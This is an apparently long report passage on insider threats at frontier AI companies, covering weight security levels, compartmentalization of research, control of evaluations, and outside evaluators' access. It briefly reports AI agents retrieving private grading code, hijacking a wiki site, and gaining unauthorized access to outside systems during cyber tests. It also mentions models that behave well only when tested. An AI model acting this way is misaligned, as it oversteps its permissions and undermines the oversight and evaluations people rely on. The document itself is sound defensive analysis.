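| 100 | 63% | 26% |

Requiring a second approval cuts the risk to less than a tenth of its original level with 20 people, and to about two-fifths with 100. The last column overstates the danger in one way, because two compromised people may not be working for the same thief. It understates the danger in another, because an intruder who deceives one employee can often use the same trick on a second.

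### Encryption while the model is running

Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Someone who controls the machine can then try to read them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to keep insiders from copying model weights. The chip sets aside a protected area and creates an encryption key that never leaves it. Only code that the company has checked and signed can run there, and that code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer. If it works, neither the company's administrators nor the cloud provider's can read the weights, even though they control the rest of the machine.

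RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. In 2024 it was not ready for regular use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against physical tampering with the hardware. RAND made it part of SL4, along with guards and entry systems that prevent any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval.

For SL5, RAND wanted companies to keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users, and to supervise everyone who enters. It judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach that level. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states.

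### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. The preliminary draft, dated March and published in May, comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

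An overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, fills in values that the catalogue leaves to each organization and adds advice for AI companies. For example, NIST's control on dual authorization requires two people to approve whichever commands an organization chooses. The overlay focuses this requirement on operations that involve protected weights or their encryption keys, and one of the two people must hold the highest of the task force's five staff sensitivity levels. NIST also suggests rotating the approvers, which makes collusion harder.

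The draft's central idea is the weight enclave, a small isolated network inside a larger network that has no outside connections. The enclave contains the weights and the systems that must read them, including those for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. Everything else stays outside, including experiments that AI models design and run. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave. To stay within the limit, a company could send only a model's final answer and leave out its intermediate reasoning.

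Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. An interpretability researcher who now types a command, looks at the result and tries another would have to write the analysis in advance and submit it for testing. This would make it much harder to slip in a command that copies the weights, but it would slow research that depends on quick trial and error.

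Under the draft, each enclave must fit in one facility, and transfers above the data limit must travel on encrypted drives. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to stop, or exchange updates on drives once a day. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encrypted long-distance connections could be made safe enough to avoid this, and whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to resist a state without a government's help.

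Suitable chips may not be available in time. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to help isolate their memory, and chip makers' security claims don't cover physical attacks. An insider might also combine several approved operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic bases its commitments on the protections for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. In October 2024 it published non-binding plans for these protections, which are still listed beside its policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Employees would get only temporary access to weights, and would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get another employee's approval. Researchers would have tools that work without direct access to the weights. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it reported that it was using two-party authorization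 for access to weights and limiting the rate of outgoing data.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve those protections. For AI that can automate AI research, it also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or models. The policy's strongest standard for insiders is only a recommendation to the whole industry. Under that standard, even malicious staff with the highest access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

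The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" capability threshold, but doesn't define that security by RAND's levels. In its August 2025 description of GPT-5's safeguards, the company listed access control, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. It published no limit on the number of people with access.

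The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that automate it. Since RAND left insiders out of SL2, the recommendation for weapons and cyberattacks implies no particular protection against staff.

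OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have tightened their rules since publishing those versions, so the comparison with Anthropic's 2026 policy is not entirely fair. In these documents, none of the three companies guarantees that an employee with access to the weights could not steal them.

Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic commissions a yearly review by another organization of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't cover how well its security works. The company also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and it must have a report reviewed externally if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out important information. Neither review requires anyone to try to copy the weights. RAND's SL3 includes such a test, in which a skilled outside team gets an employee's credentials and attacks the system from inside.

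### The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders the standard was meant to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

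Under that definition, an insider counts as sophisticated because of their access, even if they know little about hacking. The standard therefore covered a salesperson who tried to break into the research systems, but not a researcher who already used them. Critics suspected that Anthropic had changed the wording because it could not meet the old version. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show how secure the company was. An Anthropic employee later defended a limited standard, arguing that models at this level mainly raise the danger from individuals and small groups of terrorists, so stopping most opportunistic thieves would be enough.

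In November 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that Anthropic's model weights can be no safer than the cloud providers that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which the post took to include teams at those providers. One of the providers is Google, which builds competing models. The post concluded that Anthropic probably could not withstand such teams.

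The Anthropic employee first suggested that some of the providers' staff might count as sophisticated insiders and so be excluded from the promise. The critic objected that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would expect 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the providers had authorized access, and explained that the exclusion was meant for people authorized to access the weights. The promise covered provider staff who could only reach the machines. The employee believed Anthropic was well protected against them, but had not personally checked every control.

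Another reply cited Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed to prevent Amazon's staff from reading customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in it. The critic answered that a competent team with unlimited access to the hardware could still extract the weights.

Nitro protects well against an Amazon administrator logging in and copying the files, but less well against someone opening the machine, since both RAND and Thiergart and colleagues found that the protections built into commercial AI chips don't extend to physical attacks. But the critic's case also requires the attackers to get past guards, cameras and colleagues and spend time alone with the right machines, which nobody has publicly shown is possible. A supervised attempt at a provider's data centre would provide much better evidence than more argument about the definition of an insider.

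The 2026 policy promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections, but it is unclear whether the 2025 exclusions still apply. If they do, the promise doesn't cover the employees who could copy the weights most easily.

### Duties under Californian and European law

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes companies' voluntary policies as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", so it has to cover insiders. But the law sets no minimum protections, such as two-party authorization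 or a limit on the number of people with access. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises general.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to set a security goal that covers insider threats. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models.

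The code's measures resemble several of RAND's. Under these measures, companies keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, review who has access at least every six months, and limit how many people can reach the weights through less protected interfaces. They also run background checks on staff who could read or change the weights, and guard against models copying themselves. A company can use other measures if they work equally well.

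The two sets of rules also differ on reporting a theft. Under the code, a company reports a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it. SB 53 normally allows 15 days, and counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. An employee could therefore copy a model and sell it quietly without the company having to report the theft to California.

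## Dividing up research knowledge and sensitive projects

The limits on outgoing data that protect model weights offer almost no protection for research knowledge. A thief who can send out only 1 gigabyte a month could send a five-kilobyte description of a training method 200,000 times in that month, or could memorize it instead. Companies therefore try to limit how many people learn each secret and how much any one person knows.

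These secrets are valuable because better methods substitute for computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. But outsiders can sometimes work out a method from how a product behaves, as they did with the concept of reasoning models, and rivals may discover it independently. Some methods give a company an advantage for years and others for only a few weeks, so they don't all justify the same protection.

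### RAND's study of research knowledge

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a study of how to protect algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and held longer interviews with eight. The experts rated how feasible each route to the insights would be for each of RAND's five attacker classes, and how well various defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strict.

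Most of the experts worked in security. The study lists only one with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so it is probably more reliable on how spies work than on how much its measures would hinder researchers.

The study describes 44 routes, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The six new ones are watching or listening from outside a building, hiding a device inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, learning them from former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks them. Ten weeks after the study appeared, OpenAI staff found the recorder in their executive meeting room.

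The experts worried most about human intelligence, which means getting information by recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people. A stranger at a conference dinner might ask an engineer several friendly questions that each seem harmless. AI researchers are used to discussing technical work openly, and may not know which details their employer considers secret. The experts also thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Tighter permissions can't stop people from talking, though they help with passwords and configuration.

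The study's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same attacker classes as RAND's levels for weights. A company can aim for different levels, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Each insight level builds on the one below, and from ISL2 upwards the main defence is compartmentalization. The table lists some of the other measures.

| Level | Measures besides compartments | Burden on ordinary work |
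|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders; internal test models kept off the public internet | Very small |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| ISL3 | No personal devices or portable drives for AI research; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Shielded rooms, travel limits, remote work only from approved places | Changes how the company operates |
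| ISL5 | Security clearances, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Security comes before keeping work going |

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. At the higher levels, some cybersecurity specialists questioned whether shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most people with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states. Few disputed that the strictest measures would both improve security and slow research, but the experts disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified the slowdown.

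### One training method at five levels

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees discovers a training method that cuts the computing a model needs by a third. Twelve people developed the method and know all of it, and another 60 need part of it for their work. The developers test it on a cluster that hundreds of other employees use. The table shows one way to divide the method.

| Group | People | Idea | Code | Results | Finished tool |
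|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of the method | 12 | All | All | All | Yes |
| Engineers who adapt it to the company's chips | 8 | The parts they work on | The parts they work on | Speed and memory use | Yes |
| Engineers who run training jobs | 22 | No | No | Progress of their own jobs | Yes |
| Researchers who choose training data | 18 | No | No | Performance with different data | No |
| Evaluation staff | 12 | Only what affects their tests | No | Test results | The trained model |

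Results can reveal sensitive information even when the method is kept secret. An engineer whose jobs need a third less computing than before knows that the company has found something important. A list of failed experiments would save a rival time. Someone may also work out part of the method by running the finished tool repeatedly with different settings.

ISL1 does not enforce any of these divisions. The company protects its accounts and encrypts its messages, but any employee who logs in can read the developers' repository. A data researcher who wants to know how the method performs with different data can look it up, and so can a thief with any one of 2,000 passwords.

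At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it. The data researcher now asks their manager, who asks the developers' team leader. The team leader sends a summary that leaves out the method. This takes longer, and the team leader may misjudge what the researcher needs. Limiting access this way also depends on people being careful. For example, the developers might restrict their repository but leave a copy of the code in the cluster's common storage, where hundreds of people can read it.

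ISL3 turns these habits into formal compartments. The company gives the method a meaningless codeword, lists the people who may see each part, and has the login system enforce the list. Members of each compartment sign a confidentiality agreement for it. A developer prepares the summary for the data researchers and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. In the study's example, the first transfer between two compartments also sets off an alert, because someone collecting secrets from several compartments would leave a trail of such requests.

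On the cluster, software assembles the secret code only when a job starts and restricts or removes it afterwards, so the 22 training engineers can run the method without reading its code. But if a job fails at night, the engineer on duty can't inspect the code and may have to wake a developer.

At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls all the data team's servers still can't read the developers' files. Two developers have to approve the summary. Each recipient's copy carries a hidden mark, and the operating system tracks files made from that copy. If a data researcher uses the summary in a report, the report inherits its restrictions, and colleagues who need the rest of the report may not be able to open it. The company also has to limit or end computer sharing between sensitive compartments. It might reserve part of the cluster for the method, but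 those expensive machines would sit idle whenever the developers had nothing to run.

Hidden marks and file tracking don't work on someone who reads a summary and retells it in their own words. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest canary traps, in which the company gives people slightly different false versions of a secret and watches for one to appear outside the company. An altered training setting could still be recognizable after a retelling, but a colleague who trusted it might waste a training run.

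Under ISL5, the most sensitive compartments have separate buildings, networks and suppliers, and nobody may work in two of them at once. The data researcher doesn't know who the developers are, so the request goes through administrators who are allowed to know that the compartment exists but not its technical content. Two developers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it over on a drive under a two-person rule. The eight chip engineers would have to join the compartment full-time or stop working on the method. According to the study, separating work this way is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

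In this example, ISL2 cuts the number of people who can read the method from 2,000 to a few dozen at most, if managers follow the rules and nobody leaves copies lying around. That is most of the total reduction, and ISL2 is one of the cheapest levels. The later levels mainly make it harder to get around the rules. Even at ISL5, any of the 12 developers could give away this method, as Fuchs did with the implosion design, but not the company's other methods.

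Compartments offer less protection when researchers change teams. A researcher who spends a year in each of five compartments knows the methods used in all five, even if the company removes every old permission on time. For its most sensitive compartments, a company can reduce this build-up by limiting transfers or by requiring a waiting period in which some of the knowledge goes out of date. Both measures make it harder to move researchers to where they are most useful.

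### Project tents at OpenAI

OpenAI has used a system of compartments called "information tenting". According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, only people the company has formally "read in" to a project may see its materials or discuss it, and even senior staff can be kept out of one another's projects. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office spaces.

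Much of this information comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report that relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI. According to the report, as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. DeepSeek had allegedly used ChatGPT data to train its model, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Tents could help against spies on the staff, but they would not prevent that kind of copying, which requires only the answers a model gives its customers.

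OpenAI's early tents seem to have been crude. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The company had restricted who could enter a project but had not given people outside it the partial access they needed, such as the summary for the data researchers in the example. Maginative reports that OpenAI has since refined the approach. City AM reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

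The tents also didn't cover everything. Former OpenAI engineer Calvin French-Owen described separate Slack workspaces with several layers of permissions, according to Gizmodo. But if the descriptions of OpenAI's shared code repository are right, staff excluded from a tent's conversations could sometimes have read about the same project in its code. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI has begun to change its strategy to address security problems.

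There is less public evidence about other companies, and the security promises by Anthropic and Google DeepMind described earlier mostly concern weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many frontier companies may already have the ISL1 and ISL2 measures in place, but they did not audit any of the companies.

### What secrecy costs

Compartments make people repeat work. A team that doesn't know the training method exists may spend three months inventing something similar, or repeat an experiment that the developers already know will fail. A codeword makes this more likely, because it conceals even the subject of the project. The company can have someone compare the aims of restricted projects and introduce teams whose work overlaps, but that person then learns a great deal about every project.

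Mistakes also last longer when fewer people can see them. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows the method has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year and a 2 percent chance of noticing a particular mistake in it, independently of the others. If all 72 people know it, the chance of a leak is 52 percent and the chance that someone notices the mistake is 77 percent. If only the 12 developers know it, those chances fall to 11 percent and 22 percent. Developers are more likely than others to understand the method, but they are also likely to share the assumption that caused the mistake.

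Dividing up knowledge also makes AI assistants less useful. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) described a "Catch-22" in which an assistant can't do its job without access to too much information. A company can give each compartment its own assistant, but then no assistant could point out that teams in different compartments are working on the same problem.

Missing information can make a safety test misleading. Suppose the new method saves computing partly by training the model to write shorter reasoning that no longer reflects how it reaches its answers. The evaluation staff read that reasoning for signs of deception. Under the arrangement in the table, they learn only "what affects their tests", but the developers decide what that includes and may not know how the tests work. The evaluation staff could then approve a model based on reasoning that the training method had made unreliable.

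Senior leaders can have the same problem. If a chief executive or board hears about a project only from the people running it, they have no independent way to discover that those people skipped a test or understated a risk. An executive outside the tent may not know to ask about the project.

Secrecy can also help insiders hide misconduct. A small group with access to a company's best model could secretly train a version that favours the group's interests, or use the model for a purpose the board has not approved. In an open project, dozens of colleagues might notice and object. AI agents increase this danger because they can do work that once required more employees, each of whom could have refused or reported it. This argument is based on incentives rather than a known case, but it is a reason to treat compartments as a risk as well as a safeguard.

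### Safety reviewers with access to every compartment

A company can deal with much of this by naming a few safety reviewers and putting them on every compartment's access list from the day a project starts, so that they can read the idea, the code and the results. The reviewers also need the authority to delay a project, because otherwise they may understand a danger but be unable to act on it.

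Reviewers can't inspect a project they have never heard of, so the company needs a complete register of compartments. The reviewers can check it against the cluster's records, and any project that uses thousands of processors but isn't in the register needs an explanation. This check would miss a project small enough to be hidden in another team's computing budget, though such projects are less likely to involve training a frontier model.

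As written, ISL5 would forbid this arrangement, because it bars anyone from working across its most sensitive compartments. Separate reviewers for each compartment would satisfy the rule, but none of them could see a danger that arises only when two projects are combined, such as a method for training more capable agents and a plan to give agents wider permissions. A company that adopts ISL5 should explicitly exempt a few reviewers from this rule.

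Exempting a few reviewers from the compartment limits would make them very attractive targets for a spy. Suppose the company has ten compartments with 12 people each, and each person has a 1 percent chance a year of giving away everything they know. Without shared reviewers, the company can expect to lose about 1.1 compartments a year, with practically no chance of losing all ten. Adding three reviewers who can see everything and carry the same individual risk raises the expected loss to 1.4 compartments a year and the chance of losing all ten in one year to about 3 percent.

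That risk may be worth taking, but a company can reduce it. Reviewers can read material inside each compartment, without making copies, and the system can record what they open. For routine checks they can start with a summary, provided they can read everything behind it without asking the developers. If the company replaces reviewers often, a team will find it harder to win them over, but a growing number of former reviewers will know every secret. Long terms for a few well-protected people are probably better.

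Software that monitors AI agents in restricted projects can alert a reviewer to suspicious behaviour without showing that reviewer everything else. OpenAI now monitors its models in all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A monitor's records may contain material from every project it covers, so they need at least as much protection as the compartments they come from.

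Reviewers need independence as well as access. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told TNW that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). That makes one person responsible for all these areas, but a reporting line doesn't by itself give anyone access to a restricted project or protect reviewers whose findings would delay a valuable product. Reviewers need a way to reach the board without going through the managers they are reviewing.

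Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, in an incident closely resembling the later attack on Hugging Face. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Although nothing indicates that compartments caused this silence, the case suggests that informing more people inside a company won't necessarily inform the public. A company therefore also needs rules on which findings its reviewers must report outside.

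Ordinary members of a compartment also need someone they can tell about a danger. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three employees who, it told CBS News, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Riley (2026) identifies them as safety researchers in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*. Some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A company has good reason to enforce its rules on confidential material, whatever the motive for breaking them. But strict enforcement may also deter people from raising a real danger if they don't know whom they are allowed to tell.

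Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at ISL2, but describe it as a way to report security concerns. A company should extend it to safety concerns. Each compartment's confidentiality agreement should also name the reviewers and board members that people in the compartment may always talk to about the project. The agreement could also name an outside body that has agreed to protect the information. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends defined levels of access for outside evaluators, so that security concerns don't prevent important safety tests.

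Each compartment should also have an end date, when reviewers and managers decide whether the secret is still worth keeping. If rivals have already published the training method, the company can open the code to everyone who could improve it.

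## Controlling access to evaluations and unreleased models

Evaluation staff need to know what happens in restricted projects, but their tests need protection from the people who work on those projects. Test questions can leak into training, and someone can alter a result or the threshold used to interpret it. Hazardous material, or a model without its safeguards, can reach people who don't need it.

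The people who train a model benefit most from a good score, so a company should keep them away from the answers and the grading, much as banks keep traders from confirming their own trades. It could divide the rights like this:

| Role | Can read | Can run | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question writers | Their own questions and answers | Trial versions of the test, on older models | Drafts, until the test is final |
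| Test staff | Questions and the model's answers | The final test, on a locked copy of the model | Nothing |
| Graders | Questions, answer key and the model's answers | The scoring program | Scores, with a second grader's approval for corrections |
| Model trainers | Practice questions and overall scores | Practice tests | The model, but not the locked copy |
| Release decision-makers | Scores, thresholds and the test's known weaknesses | Nothing | Thresholds, before testing starts |

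In a small company, the same person may have to run and grade tests, which does little harm. It is much more dangerous for someone who trains a model to be able to read the answer key to its tests or change its scores, so combining training access with either of these permissions belongs on the company's list of toxic combinations.

Programs need similar limits. The account that collects training data shouldn't be able to read the evaluation folders, and a model under test shouldn't be able to reach the scoring program. OpenAI's agents retrieved private grading code during the July 2026 incident.

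### How tests leak into training

Employees can leak evaluations by accident. Someone might paste a question into a chat channel to discuss a strange answer, and months later a program might collect the channel's messages as training data. Companies try to filter out evaluation material, but the filters can fail. Anthropic had one of its models review the company's August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, the model criticized, among other things, the repeated failure of a mechanism for excluding data and the leak of some evaluations into training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

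Trainers can also inflate a score without seeing any questions, if they can run the test often enough. If a model can answer half of all questions of a certain kind, chance will typically move its score on a test of 100 such questions about five points up or down. A team that submits 20 equally capable versions and reports the best can expect a score of about 59 percent, if chance affects each version independently. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so the real gain would be smaller, but it is still a reason to limit how often trainers can run the final test.

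A researcher who moves from the testing team to a training team will remember some of the test questions. The company can remove the researcher's old permissions on the day of the move, but it also needs new questions.

### The FrontierMath episode

Having an outside organization write the test doesn't solve the problem if the company can still see the answers. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI's o3 model, announced the next month, set a record on it. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 forum post, pointed out that nobody had publicly disclosed the funding before December 20, the day o3 was announced. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder.

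Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

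This does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders had only a verbal promise to rely on. A company can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by choosing training data that covers the same branches of mathematics. Epoch AI was still finalizing the held-out set when it published its clarification, so the set was unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score.

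A company that runs a model on its own computers can record every question a tester sends, so withholding only the solutions is a sensible compromise. This stops working once the company's staff or models can solve the problems themselves.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. It also developed a newer set of problems, *Open Problems*, independently of OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians have tried and failed to solve these problems, so there were no solutions to leak when the set launched in July 2026. A program called a verifier checks each answer. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, though only OpenAI had done so by the launch. A buyer could train a model to exploit mistakes in a verifier, but Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

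The original benchmark has changed less. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses.

### Changing results and thresholds

A company can't lock an answer key permanently, because tests contain mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42 percent of the total. A dishonest grader could disguise a favourable change as a correction. To make that harder, a company can keep every old version of the key and rescore all the models it has tested, which would reveal a correction that helps only one of them.

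The right to dismiss a warning also needs limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on the environments in which its models train. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings from these checks as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Changing a threshold is easier than falsifying a score, and a company can do it openly and for good reasons. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once applied to any AI that could give threat actors significant help. According to The Next Web, the company rewrote it to apply to AI that can replace scarce experts. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that its models might give relevant threat actors significant help but did not meet the new threshold. That finding might well have met the old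 one. If a company changes a threshold after testing has begun, it should report the result under both versions so that readers can tell whether the model or the standard changed.

### Models without safeguards

Testing for dangerous abilities requires a model that doesn't refuse. If a model declines to help design a weapon, testers learn that its safeguards worked, but not what a thief could do with the model after removing them. Companies therefore keep "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also lists "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour, and models trained on hazardous data to find out how dangerous they could become.

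Few people need any of these. Test staff need to run them, and graders with the right expertise need to read the answers. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know that it produced a workable recipe for a toxin, but doesn't need the recipe.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes security strong enough to stop OC4 attackers for any internal model that is riskier than the company's best public one. The argument is persuasive for helpful-only models, since a thief would not have to remove any safeguards. But safety researchers use these models most, so they would bear much of the inconvenience. The company would also need a complete inventory of its models, because versions made for a small research project may never go through an evaluation. Anthropic's report describes an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through the full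 set of pre-release tests.

Access to a model without safeguards can spread by mistake. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

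Anthropic later had a model check every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. An access review would have missed this excess access, which did not build up through privilege creep. The contractors were supposed to have access to the platforms, and their permissions did not show that the filters were off.

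### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators can check claims that a company has an interest in making, but giving them access makes them insiders too. The EU's code of practice commits companies to giving evaluators "sufficient access", including to model versions without safeguards where appropriate, but it doesn't define what is sufficient.

RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, studied which kinds of access create which risks. It consulted 39 experts, partly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. The experts included evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies, and some reviewed drafts early in 2026. Google supported the project. The study covers closed models, whose weights are not public, and leaves out government regulators.

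RUSI distinguishes three levels of access for evaluators. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information and the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the company's development documents.

The matrix has eight rows for types of access and eight columns for risks. "High" means that the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, "medium" that it helps substantially, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. This is a selection:

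| Access | Stealing the model | Altering the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | No rating | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | No rating | Medium | High | No rating |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | No rating | Low | Medium | High | No rating |
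| Computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The other columns cover stolen credentials, harmful use of the model, and learning enough about how a company built a model to make a similar one. RUSI considers the right to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall.

RUSI calls the ratings indicative and says some of the threats are hypothetical. An evaluator who could still read a model's weights a month after finishing would plainly be a risk, even though the matrix has no rating for lasting permission to read a model's internals. RUSI's real-world example of access that outlasts the work is a contractor that left a folder open to the public. That is a different failure, so there is little public evidence that evaluators keep access too long.

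The proposed safeguards combine technical controls, procedures and contract terms. To keep access from outlasting an evaluation, for example, RUSI recommends credentials that expire automatically, a checklist for ending each evaluation, and a contractual end date. It also recommends guarding against theft with session logs, screening of evaluators' staff, and protected environments from which nobody can export the weights. Developers are responsible for the technical controls and share responsibility for most of the other safeguards with the evaluators.

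### Deep access and a wider circle of insiders

Evaluators have good reasons to want more access to a model than sending prompts and reading answers. They can try only a limited number of prompts, and they may misjudge why the model answered as it did. A model that recognizes a test might also behave well only during the test, and evaluators are more likely to notice this if they can examine its internals.

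But each outside organization adds people whose job changes and departures the AI company may not hear about. We assumed earlier that each person has a 1 percent chance a year of turning against the company or losing control of their account. If 20 employees can read the weights, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 18 percent. Giving the same access to two people at each of five outside organizations raises it to 26 percent, and giving it to six people at each raises it to about 40 percent.

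The company can reduce the danger further by letting evaluators study the weights on its own computers, through an interface that prevents copying. But the company can then see the evaluators' questions and methods, and could train its next model to pass. A contract can forbid such training, but the evaluators would have to trust the company to comply, as Epoch AI did.

Evaluators can also cause harm without stealing anything if they run a powerful model in a badly secured environment. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same partner. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, as is standard for such tests, and had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left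 them connected. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for using the model must stay outside it. Evaluators must check the configuration before each evaluation and monitor the model while it works.

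### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

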